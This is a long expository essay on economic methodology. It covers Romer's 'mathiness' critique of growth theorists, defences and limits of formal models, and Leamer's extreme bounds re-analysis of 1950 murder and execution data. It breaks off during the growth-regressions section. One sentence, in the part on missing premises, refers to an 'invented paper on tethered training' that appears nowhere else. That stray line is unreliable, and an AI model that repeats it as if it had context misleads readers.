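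Romer compared this to a physicist's claim to have built a perpetual motion machine. Andolfatto's paper explicitly assumes constant returns in rival inputs, so Euler's theorem applies and leaves no income for a nonrival idea. If the model is consistent, the leaders' profits must be the return on something scarce, perhaps each firm's effort to acquire the technology, and know-how of that kind is a rival input. The model could then be sound and Andolfatto's word "nonrivalous" wrong, which would be a smaller fault than denying a theorem. Lucas and Moll were more careful in a passage that Digitopoly quotes, where they call knowledge "partially rival" because acquiring it takes effort.

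Andolfatto also defended price-taking as a convenience. He doubted that giving one firm a brief monopoly would have changed his main results. He added that monopolistic competition is also arbitrarily restrictive, because each firm may charge only a single price, whereas real shops offer quantity discounts. His point holds in the phone example, where a monopolist who charged 1 per unit plus a subscription fee could pay for the design without losing a quarter of the benefit.

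Another economist and blogger, Robert Waldmann, took up Boldrin and Levine's remark that competitive prices can exceed marginal cost when firms have limited capacity. Romer had called this bizarre. Waldmann imagined a vast number of people who all have the same idea at the same moment and can together make at most 2 units, each costing 1 and selling for 3. No individual can influence the price, everyone produces at full capacity, and their total profit is 4 (Waldmann gives it as 2, apparently by mistake). He admitted that the set-up was crazy, but said that perfect competition in general was crazy too.

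Romer's article argues that the profits in this kind of case are really payments to an input in fixed supply, which here is capacity. The inventors collect the 4 because they own all the capacity. If anyone who heard of the idea could build more, competition would eliminate the profit and, with it, the reward for inventing.

Waldmann's more interesting point was that "price-taking" has two meanings. It can mean that a firm has no influence on prices, or only that it behaves as if it had none. He described a company whose production managers treat the price as fixed, while its sales staff know that it isn't but have no incentive to tell them. That firm has market power but still takes prices, and so loses some profit. In *Reactions to "Denialism"*, Romer accepted this as a theory, provided that its author stated the assumption. But he insisted that an economist who assumes competitive equilibrium,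 which by definition includes profit-maximising firms, must accept what follows from it.

Michael Mandler later tried to supply the missing definition in *Competitive Information Discovery*. He describes a price rule that removes firms' influence on prices, so that economists can study discovery separately from market power. He says the first task is to define competitive equilibrium when firms discover information, and he leaves for later work some questions about whether such an equilibrium exists. The paper supports Romer's complaint that economists had used the phrase without settling what it meant in this setting, but it also suggests that price-taking theories of innovation are a legitimate project.

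### The charge of academic politics

Romer thought his opponents had stopped doing science. He described science as a process that leads people to agree on what is true, and politics as one that must produce decisions even when people disagree. Political factions therefore gain by exaggerating their differences and using evocative, ambiguous words. He saw this behaviour in Joan Robinson's campaign in the 1950s against the standard concept of capital, and among the defenders of price-taking.

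Romer traced the recent case to the Chicago economists George Stigler and Milton Friedman, who he said opposed monopolistic competition because they feared its influence on government policy. By 2015, he argued, that motive had gone, but hostility to the theory remained as a sign of group membership. He compared his own change of models to a gang member wearing a rival gang's colours. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* quotes his inference that the traditionalists had turned to politics "presumably because they were losing the scientific debate".

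The evidence for this is thin. Romer pointed out that McGrattan and Prescott never explain why price-taking without a foundation in individual behaviour is better than market power with one. That is a fair criticism of their article, but it doesn't reveal their reasons. Boldrin and Levine list Andolfatto and MacDonald's paper and one by Prescott and McGrattan as applications of their theory of competitive innovation, so there was a shared research programme, but most successful theories have one. Romer also attributed to his opponents a vow never to consider a model with a monopoly in it, without naming anyone who had made it. Andolfatto said he knew of no economist who held that view.

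Romer made at least one mistake about who was on which side. He accused Nick Rowe of laying a "smoke screen" for the price-takers. Rowe answered that he had used monopolistic competition before it became fashionable and had written a post about an economy in which all goods are nonrival. Scott Sumner quotes the reply in TheMoneyIllusion's *Further thoughts on Paul Romer*. Rebuttals by Andolfatto and others had already made Sumner a little more sceptical of Romer's project, but he wrote that Rowe's remark was what really set him off.

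Others explained mathiness without blaming factions. In *Paul Romer on Mathiness* (Noahpinion, 2015), Noah Smith suggested that Romer's targets argued loosely because they were famous and journals indulge famous authors. He saw mathiness throughout macroeconomic theory, including in most of its best models. Joshua Gans of Digitopoly suspected that competition for space in the top journals did more harm than politics, because it rewards big claims over careful details.

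Romer also drew criticism for what he wanted to do with the offenders. When he announced the article in *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, he compared price-taking and monopolistic competition to the rival theories that the Sun orbits the Earth and that the Earth orbits the Sun, and said scientists had to agree on one and move on. He called persistent disagreement a sign that some participants had abandoned scientific norms, and said the usual remedy was to exclude them. In Econlib's *Shun the Paper* (2015), Sumner replied that refusing to read brilliant economists because of their methods in a single paper would only make the profession more closed-minded.

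Matthew Watson (2015), a political economist at Warwick, thought Romer had defined pluralism out of existence. People want different things from economic institutions, he argued, so economic theories will always differ. Andolfatto saw "a healthy clash of ideas" between Romer's theory and its competitors. Watson's argument applies better to policy than to this dispute, since no difference in values can make Vollrath's three statements compatible. But logic alone can't settle which of the three to give up. Economists can disagree about that in good faith for a long time, so lasting disagreement is poor evidence of bad faith. Romer's request that each side say plainly which statement it has abandoned is easier to defend.

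### The market for lemons

Romer feared more broadly that mathiness would drive out honest theory. He borrowed the mechanism from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars withdraw because that price is too low, which lowers the average further, until only lemons are on sale.

In Romer's version of the market for lemons, readers cannot easily tell mathematical theory from mathiness, so they slightly discount every article that contains mathematics. While mathiness is rare, they still find it worthwhile to work through the equations. After it has wasted their time too often, they stop taking any article with mathematics seriously. Authors then have no reason to do the hard work of tying words to symbols and symbols to observations, and they begin to cut corners.

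Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine theory article is worth 30 to readers and takes 20 in effort to write, while a mathiness article is worth 6 and takes 5. Readers can't tell them apart, so they reward every article at the average value.

| Share of articles that are genuine | Reward for any article | Author's gain from theory | Author's gain from mathiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.6 | 7.6 | 22.6 |
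| 60% | 20.4 | 0.4 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 18 | −2 | 13 |
| 0% | 6 | −14 | 1 |

Honest authors start to lose once the share of genuine work falls below about 58%, and eventually only mathiness is left, because it takes little effort to produce. Romer thought it might then serve as entertainment, like a card trick in which everybody expects some sleight of hand.

In every row, the reward for mathiness is 15 higher than for theory, because mathiness takes 15 less effort. If authors cared only about this reward, the shift to mathiness would begin at once. Something else must hold it back, such as an author's own standards or the prospect of losing a reputation worth more than 15. Romer recalled that when he learned mathematical economics, mathiness did put an author's reputation at risk. His prediction therefore depends heavily on whether people still check each other's work. The comparison with used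 cars is imperfect, because a reader who finds a fault in a paper can publish it and warn everyone else.

Romer's evidence that nobody checked the mathematics was a flaw in Lucas (2009). The proof requires the fraction α/γ to be less than 1. But a formula on the same page, γ = αγ/(γ + δ), makes α equal to γ + δ, so the fraction is greater than 1 whenever δ is positive. If γ and δ are both 0.02, it is 2. Romer concluded that colleagues, referees and editors were not paying attention to the mathematics. One oversight can't support such a general conclusion. His other example points to a different failure, since he and others noticed the problem with the limits in Lucas and Moll, and the journal published the article anyway.

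Gans's own experience fits both stories. He once relied on a published theorem that turned out to be wrong. Referees checked his paper carefully enough to spot the mistake, asked him to repair it, and rejected the paper when he couldn't. Nobody ever corrected the original article, and the author who had made the mistake faced no penalty.

Freshwater sympathisers gave Romer another reason to worry when they told him that everybody does it. In *Freshwater Feedback Part 1*, he took them to mean that economists argue like lawyers, who must not say anything false but can leave out facts that weaken their case. He described the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody does. He thought most economists were still cooperating, and that they kept cooperation going by criticising cheats publicly. His critics believed that cooperation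 had already collapsed, so it was unfair to single anybody out. Piketty and Zucman, by contrast, denied the charge but agreed that such conduct would be wrong.

Romer was confident that most economists were still cooperating, but his article suggested that growth theory might already have reached the point where readers expect mathiness. Both can be true if the damage was confined to that field, but then the lemons argument describes only a risk to the rest of economics. Nobody in the exchange offered figures on whether mathiness was spreading.

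If the danger is that readers stop checking, the obvious remedy is to make checking easier. In the *Cowbell* post, Romer proposed that economists presume a paper needs no mathematical theory unless the author shows what the mathematics adds, and that they reject any theory too opaque for a reader to spot-check the words against the equations. These rules would discourage mathiness, but they would also shut out some difficult work that is sound, because a referee who can't follow an argument may blame the writing when the difficulty lies in the subject.

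## Arguments for formal models in economics, and their limits

Romer's article revived the older complaint that economics contains too much mathematics, although Romer did not share it. In 1997 Mark Blaug, a historian of economic thought, wrote that modern economics was sick and had become an intellectual game played for its own sake. *On the Problem of Formalism in Economics* (Hodgson, 2006) used "Modern Economics is Sick" as its first heading and began with Tony Lawson's book *Reorienting Economics*. Lawson had argued that mathematical models need regularities of the form "whenever this happens, that follows", which are rare in social life.

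Work that ties every word to a symbol can still be the kind of intellectual game Blaug objected to, and mathiness can appear in work on urgent problems. Most defenders of formal models were answering complaints like Blaug's, so their arguments may not answer Romer's.

### Making the accounts add up

Paul Krugman argued in a 1998 essay, *Two Cheers for Formalism*, that outsiders who attack formalism are usually complaining that economists insist on arithmetic that refutes a favourite belief. Socialscience.international's *What Role Should Mathematics Play in Economics?* quotes the essay at length.

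Krugman's main example was a popular story about globalisation, in which companies move their capital to poor countries where wages stay low however productive the workers become. In this story, those workers can't afford imports, so rich countries lose both their capital and their export markets. Krugman objected that a nation's current account (trade, plus payments such as interest and profits) and its capital account (the net flow of investment) must sum to zero.

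If a country with no foreign debts exports goods worth $120 billion and imports goods worth $100 billion, foreigners have paid it $20 billion more than it has paid them. Whether its residents keep the money as dollars or buy foreign bonds with it, they now hold $20 billion in claims on foreigners, so capital has flowed out. To receive a net inflow of $30 billion, the country would have to import $30 billion more than it exports.

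Newly industrialising countries that attract capital should therefore run deficits. But if their productivity rose while their wages stayed low, they would undersell everyone and run surpluses. Krugman concluded that the assumption that wages would stay low was probably wrong, so he looked at the data. Of 25 emerging economies listed in *The Economist*, 17 had trade deficits and 20 had current account deficits. Pay in newly industrialising Asia had risen from 8% of the American level in 1975 to 32% in 1995.

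His two counts differ, so at least three countries had a current account deficit without a trade deficit. For example, a country that exports $20 billion more than it imports, but owes foreigners $30 billion in interest, would have a current account deficit of $10 billion and a net capital inflow of the same size. Krugman allowed for this case by writing that countries with net capital inflows would "probably" run trade deficits.

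Krugman was less careful when he wrote that a country can't receive large capital inflows while exporting much more than it imports. That is true only of net inflows. In the 2000s China attracted a great deal of foreign investment and ran large trade surpluses, and its central bank balanced the accounts by buying foreign bonds. Anyone who defends the popular story has to include something like these purchases, and the equation is useful because it makes that clear. The equation alone doesn't show what will happen to wages, which is why Krugman needed the data.

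He made a similar point about growth abroad. Many people are sure that it makes rich countries poorer, and some business enthusiasts are just as sure that it enriches everyone. Economists learned from models by John Hicks and Harry Johnson that it can do either, depending on how it changes the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Krugman thought people could understand this result in plain English but would have struggled to discover it that way.

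This is a good answer to people who think equations only obscure things, but it doesn't address Romer's complaint. Krugman pointed out that none of the last ten winners of the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for economists under 40, had worked mainly on perfectly competitive markets. He admitted that economists produce a lot of irrelevant modelling, but asked whether it matters if nobody reads it. Romer's targets, however, included two Nobel laureates, Lucas and Prescott, whose work people certainly read.

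### Clarity and generality

Paul Samuelson, who did much to make economics mathematical, argued in 1952 that mathematics and prose are logically the same, since anything you can prove in one you can in principle prove in the other. Mathematics has the practical advantage of making it easier to see each assumption and check each step in a long chain of reasoning.

Gérard Debreu went further in his *Theory of Value* (1959). He set out the theory of markets as a list of axioms and kept the mathematics logically separate from any interpretation of it. This made the theory general. A "commodity" is just something with a quantity and a price, so economists can read it as an umbrella delivered in London next Tuesday, or as one delivered there that day only if it rains. Under the second reading, theorems about ordinary trade become theorems about trade under uncertainty without new proofs.

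A proof that holds for any reading of a symbol is no evidence that a particular reading makes sense, so each new interpretation needs its own defence. McGrattan and Prescott could call an input "location" without changing their algebra, and Romer objected to that label. Under Debreu's separation, a bad interpretation does not invalidate the proof, but readers have to spot it themselves.

Samuelson also expected mathematical theory to help economists converge on a testable truth as statistical findings accumulated. About forty years later he admitted that this had not happened, according to Nicholas Gruen in Evonomics. Economists can agree on what follows from an assumption and still disagree about whether the assumption is true.

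### Cases, libraries and criticism

In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) propose an explanation for why economists keep using assumptions they know to be false. They suggest that economists often treat a model as a case to compare with other cases, much as a doctor remembers earlier patients, rather than as a general rule.

Their example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $100, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both players care only about money, the second should accept even $1, so the first should offer no more than that. People in experiments often behave differently. These results would refute a rule that people offer $1, but not a model treated as a case, because one case can't refute another. An economist advising on a real negotiation has to judge whether it is more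 like the model or more like the experiment.

Romer himself reasoned this way when he compared mathematical papers to Akerlof's used cars. But the approach makes models hard to criticise, because Gilboa and colleagues let whoever uses a model judge its similarity to the real case. In *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, the philosopher N. Emrah Aydinonat objects that this is too vague to be useful, since anything resembles anything else in some respect.

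Dani Rodrik's *Economics Rules* (2015) offers a partial remedy. He describes economics as a growing library of models and says economists should choose one whose critical assumptions fit the situation. An assumption is critical if changing it would change the conclusion.

A $12 minimum wage can eliminate jobs or add them, depending on how much employers compete for workers. If many employers compete for workers who each produce $10 worth of goods an hour, the wage is already about $10, and nobody will pay $12. Suppose instead that a town has one employer, each worker produces $18 an hour, and nine people will work for $9, ten for $10, and so on. With nine workers, the employer makes 9 × $9 = $81 an hour. Hiring a tenth means paying all ten $10, which cuts profit to $80, so the employer stops at nine. With a $12 minimum, twelve people want the jobs and each brings in $6 of profit, so the employer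 hires all twelve.

Both models are logically sound, and the critical assumption is the number of employers, which an economist can check. Rodrik's method is sensible for economists who check it, but someone who wants a particular answer will also find a model in the library that gives it.

A model can be useful even to an economist who has no prediction to offer. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, imagine a government that uses current sales to estimate the revenue from a new wine tax. If 100 million bottles sell each year, it might expect $100 million from a tax of $1 a bottle. An economist can object that people will probably buy less wine, without knowing how much less. By the paper's definitions, a theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows under every plausible way of modelling the situation, and it can be used to criticise an argument if the argument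 fails under at least one plausible way. Krugman's reply to the globalisation story is an especially strong criticism, because the accounts add up in every model.

Most criticisms are weaker than that. Aydinonat gives the example of an official who proposes compulsory face masks on the evidence that masks block viruses. An economist cites a 1975 model by Sam Peltzman, in which drivers with safer cars take more risks, and demands proof that masks won't make people careless. The official now has to produce evidence, although the economist has produced none about masks. Studies of whether safer cars lead to riskier driving have had mixed results. The economist has raised a fair question, but the model shows only that the effect is possible.

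### The missing premises

Aydinonat proposes treating a model as an argument whose premises are the model's assumptions and whose conclusion is its result. The conclusion is then true of the imagined world in the model. To draw a conclusion about the real world, an economist needs further premises, which Aydinonat recommends writing out.

Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition is a good test of the arguments for formal models. Suppose two ice-cream sellers charge the same price on a 100-metre beach, and bathers walk to the nearer one. If the sellers stand at 20 and 80 metres, each serves half the beach. If the seller at 20 metres moves to 70, she serves everyone up to the 75-metre mark. Each seller gains by moving towards the other until they stand side by side in the middle. Hotelling thought this kind of competition explained why rival products are so alike.

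But Hotelling's sellers also chose their prices, and in 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and two colleagues found a mistake in this part of his analysis. Sellers who stand close together can steal each other's customers with a small price cut, so no stable pair of prices exists. When they changed the formula for the cost of walking, stable prices existed again, but the sellers no longer ended up in the middle.

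Aydinonat then imagines an economist who uses the beach model to explain why rival airlines schedule their flights at similar times. The explanation needs five more premises, including that a departure time works like a position on the beach, that airlines compete only on price and timing, and that a regulation had stopped them from competing on price. Researchers can investigate each premise, and the explanation is only a possibility until they do.

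The invented paper on tethered training omits the premise that a small change to a photograph is still small when it reaches the last layer. Readers who saw that premise written down would want evidence for it. Aydinonat's method makes a missing premise much harder to overlook, though it does not show whether the premise is true.

### Models that only test consistency

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, compare economic models to an architect's miniature of a town square. The architect might build it to show a square that exists, to propose a new one, or to test whether a set of buildings would fit. They call a model with the third purpose analytical. It explores whether certain ideas are consistent with each other, and its author need not predict or recommend anything.

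In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, the economist Robert Sugden (2023) thinks that some formal modelling is valuable and some is nearly worthless. He counts Robert Aumann's 1987 model of correlated equilibrium as valuable. Game theorists often assume that every player is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It wasn't obvious that this endless chain made sense, but Aumann built a consistent mathematical structure that contains it. He also proved that if such players begin with the same beliefs, their choices form a correlated equilibrium.

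A traffic light gives a simple example of such an equilibrium. Two drivers approach a crossing, and the light shows green to one and red to the other. Each does best to obey it as long as the other does.

Aumann's article refers to facts about the world only once, and indirectly, but it can still be criticized on its own terms. Other theorists have questioned whether rational people with the same information must hold the same beliefs. Sugden and Robin Cubitt showed that Aumann's method leads to contradictions when combined with some other reasonable theories of decision. Economists routinely assume this kind of shared rationality, so it is useful to know whether the idea is coherent.

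Sugden has much less patience with economists who invent whatever assumptions will reconcile an awkward fact with standard theory. His example is a dispute in which he took part. Someone might pay at most $3 for a mug but, once she owns it, want $7 to sell it. In standard theory the two figures should be almost equal. When surveys first found such gaps, defenders of the theory replied that people had no reason to answer truthfully, and that owning something makes a person slightly richer. Behavioural economists then ran experiments with real payments, controlled for the effect of being richer, and still found the gap. They concluded that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

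Sugden thinks the defenders' proposals deserved those tests. He then imagines an opponent who, after the tests go against him, says he always knew his explanation was implausible, only wanted to show that the first results were consistent with standard theory, and will now look for an implausible explanation of the new ones. Nobody should have to spend time and money testing hypotheses that their proponents don't believe.

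Proofs of consistency do have one narrow use, which is to refute the claim that standard theory cannot produce a certain pattern. Gilboa and colleagues mention a model in which people seem to envy their neighbours' wealth but are actually concerned for their children, who will have to compete for rich spouses. The model shows that apparent envy is possible without envy. It is not evidence that parents think this way, and Sugden is right that a critic who asks for such evidence hasn't lost the argument. Gilboa and colleagues do say that economists in practice expect some plausibility from these models, but Sugden found it striking that they said so only in a footnote.

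His preferred example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, worked out with dimes and pennies on a checkerboard. Each coin moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sharp separation can emerge even if coins move only when they are in a small minority. Philosophers still disagree about whether Schelling was claiming to explain real segregation or only offering a possible explanation. Either way, Schelling started from something he had seen and wanted to know its cause.

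### Chameleons

Gilboa and colleagues also report that a theorist may present a model as a description of the world, then call it "merely an exercise" when the audience is aggressive. Sugden, who has seen economists do this, calls it bad faith because the theorist goes back to presenting the model as a description when the audience is less critical. These accounts are based on experience, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

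Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer (2014), in *Camaleones*, the Spanish translation of his essay on the misuse of models, calls a model a chameleon if people apply it to the world but treat it as pure theory whenever someone questions its assumptions. He does not object to purely theoretical models, which he calls "bookshelf" models, but he wants economists to check a model's assumptions against what they already know before applying it. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how they skip this check. People shorten "Q shows that X follows from these assumptions" to "Q shows that X", then tell sceptics that all assumptions are unrealistic or that X is "innocent until proven guilty".

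Pfleiderer's first example is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*. Leverage is the use of borrowed money, which for a bank includes deposits. In their main model the bank's assets carry no risk, and the gain from deposits grows in proportion to the share of the bank's funding that comes from them. If each $100 of deposits gains the bank $1, the best share is 100%. DeAngelo and Stulz said in their introduction that they had left out taxes, deposit insurance and managers' misbehaviour. Even so, *The Economist* reported in 2013 that they had shown that banks are better off with high leverage. Pfleiderer wrote a parody in which Bacardi and Mondavi leave liver disease and drunk driving out of their model and prove that people should drink during all their waking hours.

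The title is an example of slippage because it makes a claim about real banks that the model can't support. The disclosure in the introduction makes the slippage milder, but a newspaper still misunderstood the paper.

In Pfleiderer's other main example, the people who used the model were at fault. Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan proposed a theory in which a bank manager can demand more pay by threatening to withhold skills that the bank needs. If depositors can withdraw their money at any moment, they will rush to do so when the manager makes this threat, and fear of such a run deters the manager from making it. Pfleiderer praised the two economists for presenting this as a theory. But a group of financial economists later stated in the *Squam Lake Report*, without citing any support, that short-term debt makes bank managers more productive. Pfleiderer says that people who make this claim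 to him usually point to models like Diamond and Rajan's.

Pfleiderer compared the theory with JP Morgan's loss in 2012 of a reported $6.2 billion on trades by an employee known as the London Whale. The bank's creditors did not panic, so its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could have demanded a $6.2 billion bonus without causing a run. Pfleiderer accepts that the board would have replaced Dimon first. But if the most that Dimon could extract were $400 million, the bank would have to be even more fragile for the fear of a run to prevent that. Something other than the mechanism in the model must therefore restrain Dimon.

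People who object to checking whether a model's assumptions are realistic often cite Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that economists should judge a model only by its predictions. Pfleiderer replies that if any assumption is allowed, some absurd models will predict well by luck. For example, a model might accurately forecast inflation from the average height of the previous year's male Oscar winners. Economists would still reject it, because they know that actors' heights don't affect prices.

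Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to rejecting models in advance and want economists to test them rigorously wherever possible. Their worry is reasonable, since economists who reject models that conflict with their existing beliefs could miss a surprising truth. Physicists accept quantum mechanics although it offends common sense, but Pfleiderer answers that they do so because its predictions are correct to many decimal places, and economists rarely have tests that decisive. When he asked people how they would test whether short-term debt disciplines bankers, most rolled their eyes. A few suggested looking for a sudden outside change in how banks borrow, but such a change would also affect much else about a bank. Hatcher and Minford are right when a good test exists, but when none is likely for years, it makes little sense to ignore what is already known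 about banks.

### Whether any of this answers Romer

Piketty and Zucman's theory of wealth illustrates Krugman's point well, because other economists could use its formula to work out what the theory implies about saving. Boldrin and Levine's model is a sound argument against the claim that competition without patents or copyright can never reward an innovator, but it does not justify their title.

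McGrattan and Prescott can't claim that their model is purely analytical, because they used it to write about the American current account. Lucas and Moll have a better claim to be exploring ideas, but that doesn't excuse their misleading use of "observationally equivalent".

Krugman, Samuelson, Debreu, Rodrik and Gilboa and colleagues give reasons for economists to use mathematics, and together they are a strong reply to Blaug. Romer already agreed with most of their case. Of these defences, only the one that Sugden accepts for Aumann, that the model is purely conceptual, could answer Romer's charge, because an author who makes no claim about the world can't be stretching a theorem to support one. Economists who use this defence have to say that their model is purely conceptual before anybody challenges them, and keep saying so to audiences who would readily believe that it shows something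 about the world.

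## Leamer's re-analysis of murder data

Three decades before Romer's dispute with the growth theorists over models, Leamer, an economist at the University of California, accused people who work with data of a related kind of false rigor. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), he complained that economists presented their estimates with the formal guarantees of a single planned analysis, although they had usually run many analyses and picked among the results. Econometrics is the use of statistics to measure economic relationships, and its main tool is regression.

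A regression is a formula fitted to data. If a farmer records the crop and the amount of bird droppings on each plot of land, a regression finds the straight line closest to the points, and its slope estimates how much more crop goes with each extra kilo of droppings. In Leamer's story, the farmer sees that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that droppings are a good fertilizer. Another farmer with the same data attributes the better crops to shade. To separate the two explanations, they can add shade to the formula as a control variable, so that the slope for droppings compares plots with equal shade. This works only if some shady plots have few droppings or some sunny ones have many.

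The list of possible controls has no natural end. A farmer who controls for shade might also control for rainfall, temperature and soil depth, and theory rarely determines where to stop.

A regression also produces a standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically push the estimate from its true value. Economists usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, which happens roughly once in 20 tries when the true effect is zero. That rate assumes the researcher chose the formula in advance and ran it once. Someone who tries 20 unrelated formulas has a 64% chance of at least one significant result when there is nothing to find. The chance is lower for versions of one regression, because they overlap, but it is still above 5%.

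Leamer thought specification searches were routine in economics, with researchers fitting "many, perhaps thousands" of models and reporting the ones they liked, though often with good intentions. For example, a researcher who expects a positive effect but gets a negative one may look for a missing control, add it, and report the new, positive estimate as evidence for what she expected.

Leamer also thought that standard errors leave out the uncertainty about which controls to include. The error from a wrong list of controls doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and the data contain no information about its size. It is like the error from measuring a coin with rulers. If a room full of volunteers measured the coin and their average had a standard error of 0.013 millimetres, three more such rooms would halve the standard error, but it would be better to use a micrometer.

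### Executions and murders in 1950

Leamer's example was the death penalty. Before 1975, most researchers had found no sign that it deterred murder. That year, the economist Isaac Ehrlich published a regression on American data from 1933 to 1969. Baldus and Cole quote his estimate that one more execution a year may have meant "7 or 8 fewer murders" on average in *A Comparison of the Work of Thorsten Sellin and Isaac Ehrlich*. In 1976 the US Solicitor General, Robert Bork, cited Ehrlich's work to the Supreme Court. Other researchers showed that the result depended on which variables and observations Ehrlich had included.

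Leamer used murder rates in 44 states in 1950, taken from a study by his student Walter McManus, instead of rerunning Ehrlich's national analysis. Between 1946 and 1950, 35 of these states executed people and 9 did not. The possible explanations fell into three groups. The punishment group included the chance that a murder led to a conviction, the chance that a conviction led to an execution, and the time that murderers served in prison. The economic group covered income, poverty, unemployment and workforce participation. The social group included the shares of people who were young, male, nonwhite or living in cities, and whether the state was in the South.

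A regression with all of these variables implied that each additional execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. The estimate was slightly less than two standard errors from zero, so it was not strong evidence even before Leamer began to vary the controls.

### Extreme bounds analysis

Leamer proposed reporting how the conclusion changes across a set of assumptions. In extreme bounds analysis, the researcher picks the effect she wants to measure and divides the other variables into those she is sure belong in the regression and those she considers doubtful. She then finds the lowest and highest estimates of the effect she can get by changing how she treats the doubtful ones.

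In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how many murders each extra execution adds or prevents in a group of equally large states. She is unsure whether to control for the poverty rate and the percentage of young people. She can include or omit each one, which gives four possible regressions.

| Controls in the regression | Change in murders per extra execution |
|---|---|
| Poverty and youth | −2 |
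| Poverty only | −6 |
| Youth only | +3 |
| Neither | −1 |

In these data, each percentage point of poverty adds 1 murder and each percentage point of young people adds 4. States with one more execution also have a poverty rate 5 points higher and a share of young people 1 point lower. Leaving out poverty attributes its 5 extra murders to the execution, so the estimated effect of an execution rises from −2 murders to +3. Leaving out youth attributes to the execution the 4 fewer murders that come from having fewer young people, so the estimate falls to −6. The two controls are otherwise unrelated, so the shifts of +5 and −4 add, and leaving out both gives an estimate of −1.

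The estimates range from −6 to +3. Leamer would call the conclusion fragile because this range includes zero. A researcher who published only the first and last rows would seem to have found a small but consistent deterrent effect.

The two controls could also enter the regression as one index, such as the poverty rate plus half the percentage of young people, and the estimate would depend on the weights. Leamer's method therefore covers every weighting. If the two controls vary by the same amount among states with equal numbers of executions, an index of poverty plus 0.63 times youth gives the lowest estimate, −12, and poverty minus 1.58 times youth gives the highest, +9. Few people would choose the second index, because the regression that uses it implies that poverty prevents murder.

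### Five imagined researchers

Leamer applied this method to the 1950 data from the viewpoints of five imaginary researchers who disagreed about the causes of murder. The "right winger" is sure only that punishment matters, and the "rational maximizer" is sure that both punishment and economic conditions do. The "eye-for-an-eye" researcher is sure only that the chance of execution matters. The "bleeding heart" blames economic hardship. The fifth researcher considers murder a crime of passion and thinks the economic and social variables matter, but doubts that the punishment variables do.

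| Researcher | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | −28.66 | +1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | −25.59 | +12.37 |
| Crime of passion | −17.32 | +4.10 |

The figures are changes in murders per execution. The first two researchers can conclude that executions deter murder however they treat their doubtful variables. The other three can find regressions in which executions encourage murder. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed". He added that he had ignored another serious problem, that states may have adopted the death penalty because they had many murders.

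Leamer's conclusion is about what the data can show, and is not evidence that executions have no effect. It also depends on taking all five researchers seriously. Someone with good grounds for believing that criminals respond to both punishment and economic conditions could accept the narrow range in the second row, but she would have to defend those grounds openly, as Leamer wanted.

### The critics and Leamer's reply

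McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What will take the con out of econometrics?*, agreed that economists poorly described how they had arrived at their models. They recommended starting with a general model, simplifying it, and rigorously testing the simplified version.

The discussion-paper version of *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argues that Leamer's own remedy was no improvement. It shows that the extreme bounds depend on the F-statistic, a standard measure of how much worse a regression fits without the doubtful variables. The bounds therefore contain no information that traditional methods lack. The paper also argues that the method is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The table above supports that objection, since the five researchers differ only in which variables they doubt. But readers can see and dispute that choice,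 which they can't do when a researcher leaves regressions unreported.

A more damaging objection is that a wide range of estimates may not matter. Ericsson's *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, a Federal Reserve paper, gives an example in which the true effect is 1 and a doubtful control, whose correlation with the variable of interest is 0.5, has an effect of −3. A regression without the control gives about −0.5, so under Leamer's method the estimates would range from −0.5 to 1 and the result would count as fragile. But with 100 observations, the correct regression has a standard error of about 0.12, which puts the estimate more than eight standard errors from zero. The data also strongly favour keeping the control, so the estimate without it is no reason to doubt the result.

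Conversely, Ericsson also shows that the range can be narrow even though every regression omits the same important variable, so a narrow range doesn't prove that any of the estimates is right. A wide range is a problem only if the competing regressions can't be distinguished using the data. In 1983, Leamer and Herman Leonard had already suggested ignoring any estimate that fits the data much worse than the full regression, as a partial remedy.

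Leamer answered his critics in 1985, arguing that McAleer and his colleagues had chosen one improvised route through many possible models, and that statistical theory gave little support for dropping variables that miss an arbitrary significance threshold. He was right that their procedure is also a search, although a documented one. He also defended organised checks, saying that economists already tested important findings such as Ehrlich's, but haphazardly and in scattered papers. He would trust a conclusion only if it held across a set of assumptions wide enough to be credible.

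Leamer's style probably helped to get the subject discussed. In *Self-Interpretation* (1985), he recalled that economists had widely ignored the same ideas when he published them in a more formal, academic style.

### Millions of growth regressions

Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others have a few dozen variables that theory allows and only about a hundred countries, and they soon tried Leamer's method. Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, found that almost all the published results were fragile. One exception was the finding that countries that invest a larger share of their national income tend to grow faster. The working-paper version adds that policy as a whole seems to matter for growth, even though almost no single policy measure is strongly linked to growth independently of the others.

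In their version of the test, a few variables stay in every regression and the researcher adds up to three more from a pool. A result passes only if every estimate has the same sign and is at least two standard errors from zero. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, objected that almost any result would fail given enough regressions. He kept three variables fixed and tested 59 others, combining each with every possible trio from the remaining 58. This took 30,856 regressions per variable.

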